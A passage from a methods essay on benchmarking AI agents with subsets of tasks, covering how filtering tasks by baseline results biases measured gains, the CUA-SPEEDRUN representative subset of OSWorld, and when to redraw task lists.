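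and the second term is zero here. A paper that reports the 10 points without the conversion makes the component look two and a half times as valuable as it is.

The conversion applies to the standard error too. If 10 of the 40 kept tasks are discordant, the standard error is about √(0.25/40), or 7.9 points, which becomes 3.2 points on the full set. Running all 100 tasks gives √(0.10/100), also 3.2 points, because the same 10 tasks are discordant. The subset therefore provides the same evidence with 40% of the runs, and the team can use the remaining runs to repeat tasks or add similar ones from elsewhere.

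The calculation is wrong if the component changes outcomes on the dropped tasks. If the new version fails 3 of those 60 that the old one solved, the true gain is 1 point instead of 4. *The Regression Tax* (Tank and Nama, 2026) compared agents with and without skills (written instructions for particular procedures) in nearly 6,000 runs on office tasks, and found that some agents with skills failed tasks they had solved without them. In some cases a skill changed the agent's behaviour merely by being in the prompt, and in others its procedure replaced checks that the agent would otherwise have made.

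If an agent always solves a task, a change to the agent can only lower its score on that task, so dropping easy tasks hides losses. Dropping tasks that the agent always fails similarly hides gains. For a strong agent, most of the dropped tasks are easy, so the subset will tend to make a component that causes occasional failures look better than it is.

Running a random sample of the dropped tasks removes the need to assume that they stay the same. Suppose the versions disagree on 25% of the 40 middling tasks and 3% of the other 60. With money for 60 tasks, Neyman allocation selects all 40 middling tasks and 20 of the others, each of which counts three times in the average. The standard error for the full set is 3.9 points, a modest improvement on the 4.4 for a plain random draw of 60 tasks. Running all 100 would give 3.4.

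### Picking the tasks that the baseline has just failed

A team that wants room for improvement may run its baseline once and keep only the tasks the baseline failed. Suppose the baseline solves each of 100 tasks half the time. It fails about 50 of them in the first run, and the team then adds a component that has no effect and tries the new version on those 50. The new version solves about 25, as the unchanged baseline would if it were rerun. But the baseline's recorded score on those tasks is zero, so the component appears to add 50 percentage points.

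Most benchmarks also contain tasks that the agent nearly always solves or fails, which makes the effect smaller. The share of tasks that one run fails and an identical run then solves is V, the average of p(1 − p). The apparent gain on the failed tasks is therefore

V / (1 − resolution rate).

With V = 0.11, the typical value from Bjarnason and colleagues' repeated runs, and a resolution rate of 40%, this is 0.11/0.60, or 18 points. In 2024, a second identical run of SWE-agent solved about 7% of the tasks that the first had missed. Both figures are larger than the effect of many components.

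Requiring several failures reduces the bias without removing it. An agent that solves a task one time in ten has a 43% chance of failing it eight times in a row. Two modified versions of Nguyen's agent succeeded in 10 of 664 runs on the 83 tasks that the baseline had failed eight times. Nguyen attributes these successes to chance, but comparing them with the baseline's recorded zeros would still have added a false gain of about 1 point over the 128 tasks.

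Choosing tasks with mixed outcomes can cause the opposite error. Suppose a task has a true success rate of 10%, and the team keeps it because the baseline solved it once or twice in three pilot runs. The recorded rate for such tasks averages 37%, so an equally good new version will appear 27 points worse on them. An agent that fails most of its tasks may have many such tasks.

The remedy is to use one set of runs to choose the tasks and another to compare the versions. The team can choose tasks from public results or its own pilot, then compare both versions using only new runs on those tasks. If new baseline runs are too expensive, keeping all the tasks is better than filtering them with the same runs that will serve as the baseline. New runs remove the false gain, but if the baseline usually fails the chosen tasks, there are still few chances to observe losses.

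A version chosen by its results also needs fresh runs. Nguyen tested several changes to the small agent on 48 tasks, in three rounds, and took the best version from each round. The three winners beat the baseline by 6.2, 1.0 and 5.2 points. On new tasks, they differed from the baseline by −0.35, −0.39 and +4.10 points. Nguyen estimates that if five versions were no better than the baseline, the highest-scoring one would still lead it by 2.4 points on average.

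### Fifty tasks that resemble all 295

A team can also look for a small set of tasks that resembles the whole benchmark, instead of keeping the most informative tasks. *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) did this for agents that operate a desktop computer with mouse and keyboard. It described each of 295 tasks from the OSWorld benchmark by nine agents' scores on it, then searched for a subset with a similar mix of score patterns, including easy and hard tasks.

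They chose the smallest subset that kept the rank correlation at 0.95 or higher, even with one task more or one task fewer. To test each agent, they repeated the search without that agent's results. For OSWorld, this gave 50 tasks, which account for 15% of the total running time. The newer OSWorld2 needed 52 of its 63 tasks to meet the same criterion, so not every benchmark can be shortened much.

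The rank correlation at 50 tasks was 0.983, which for nine agents means two adjacent agents swapped ranks. The average error in the scores was 2.2 points, compared with 4.0 for random draws stratified by difficulty, but most of that advantage is probably luck, because the error was 4.4 points with 49 tasks and 4.2 with 51. With 32 tasks, the search had an error of 4.4 points and the stratified draws had 5.1, a small but more believable improvement.

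Aggarwal and colleagues also had a coding agent search for better selection methods using six models' results on OSWorld2. Over 34 attempts, the error on those six models fell from 2.43 points to 0.01, but the error on a seventh rose from 3.90 to 4.00. The greedy rule in Ndzomga's comparison probably overfits in the same way, since its correlation of 0.612 was the lowest of the five rules reported for Online Mind2Web. When only a few agents' results are available, a simple rule is safer than an elaborate search.

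A representative subset can be a poor choice for an ablation of a strong agent. GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort attempted the 50 OSWorld tasks five times. It earned full credit on 42 tasks every time and on two tasks four times out of five, and it never earned full credit on the other six. A new component could therefore earn full credit more often only on the last eight tasks. The subset is better suited to its main purpose, comparing time and cost, because every task contributes to both.

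### When to redraw the list

A list of middling tasks becomes outdated as agents improve. In the item response model, an improvement that raises the success rate on a task from 50% to 90% also raises success rates in the 30–70% band to 79–95%. Tasks that agents used to solve 10% of the time rise to 50%, so the filter has excluded some of the tasks that are now most informative.

On Terminal-Bench, the rule kept working for the three and a half months that Ndzomga's data cover. Fifty-one agents joined the original 50, and the rank correlation stayed at 0.975 when each new agent was ranked on tasks chosen from earlier results. Ndzomga warns that a sudden jump in ability would make the list unreliable sooner than gradual progress would. Ndzomga recommends keeping the list fixed, running the full benchmark occasionally, and choosing new tasks if the rank correlation falls below 0.75.

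That threshold is too loose for an ablation, since a list can still rank a wide range of agents when it has become too easy for the one being tested. The baseline's results are a more direct guide. Once the baseline solves more than about 85% of the chosen tasks, most of them provide less than half the information of a task it solves half the time, and the team should look for harder ones. A new model is also a reason to check the baseline's solve rate, even if the harness hasn't changed. After redrawing the list, the team has to rerun the baseline, because scores on the old and new tasks aren't comparable.
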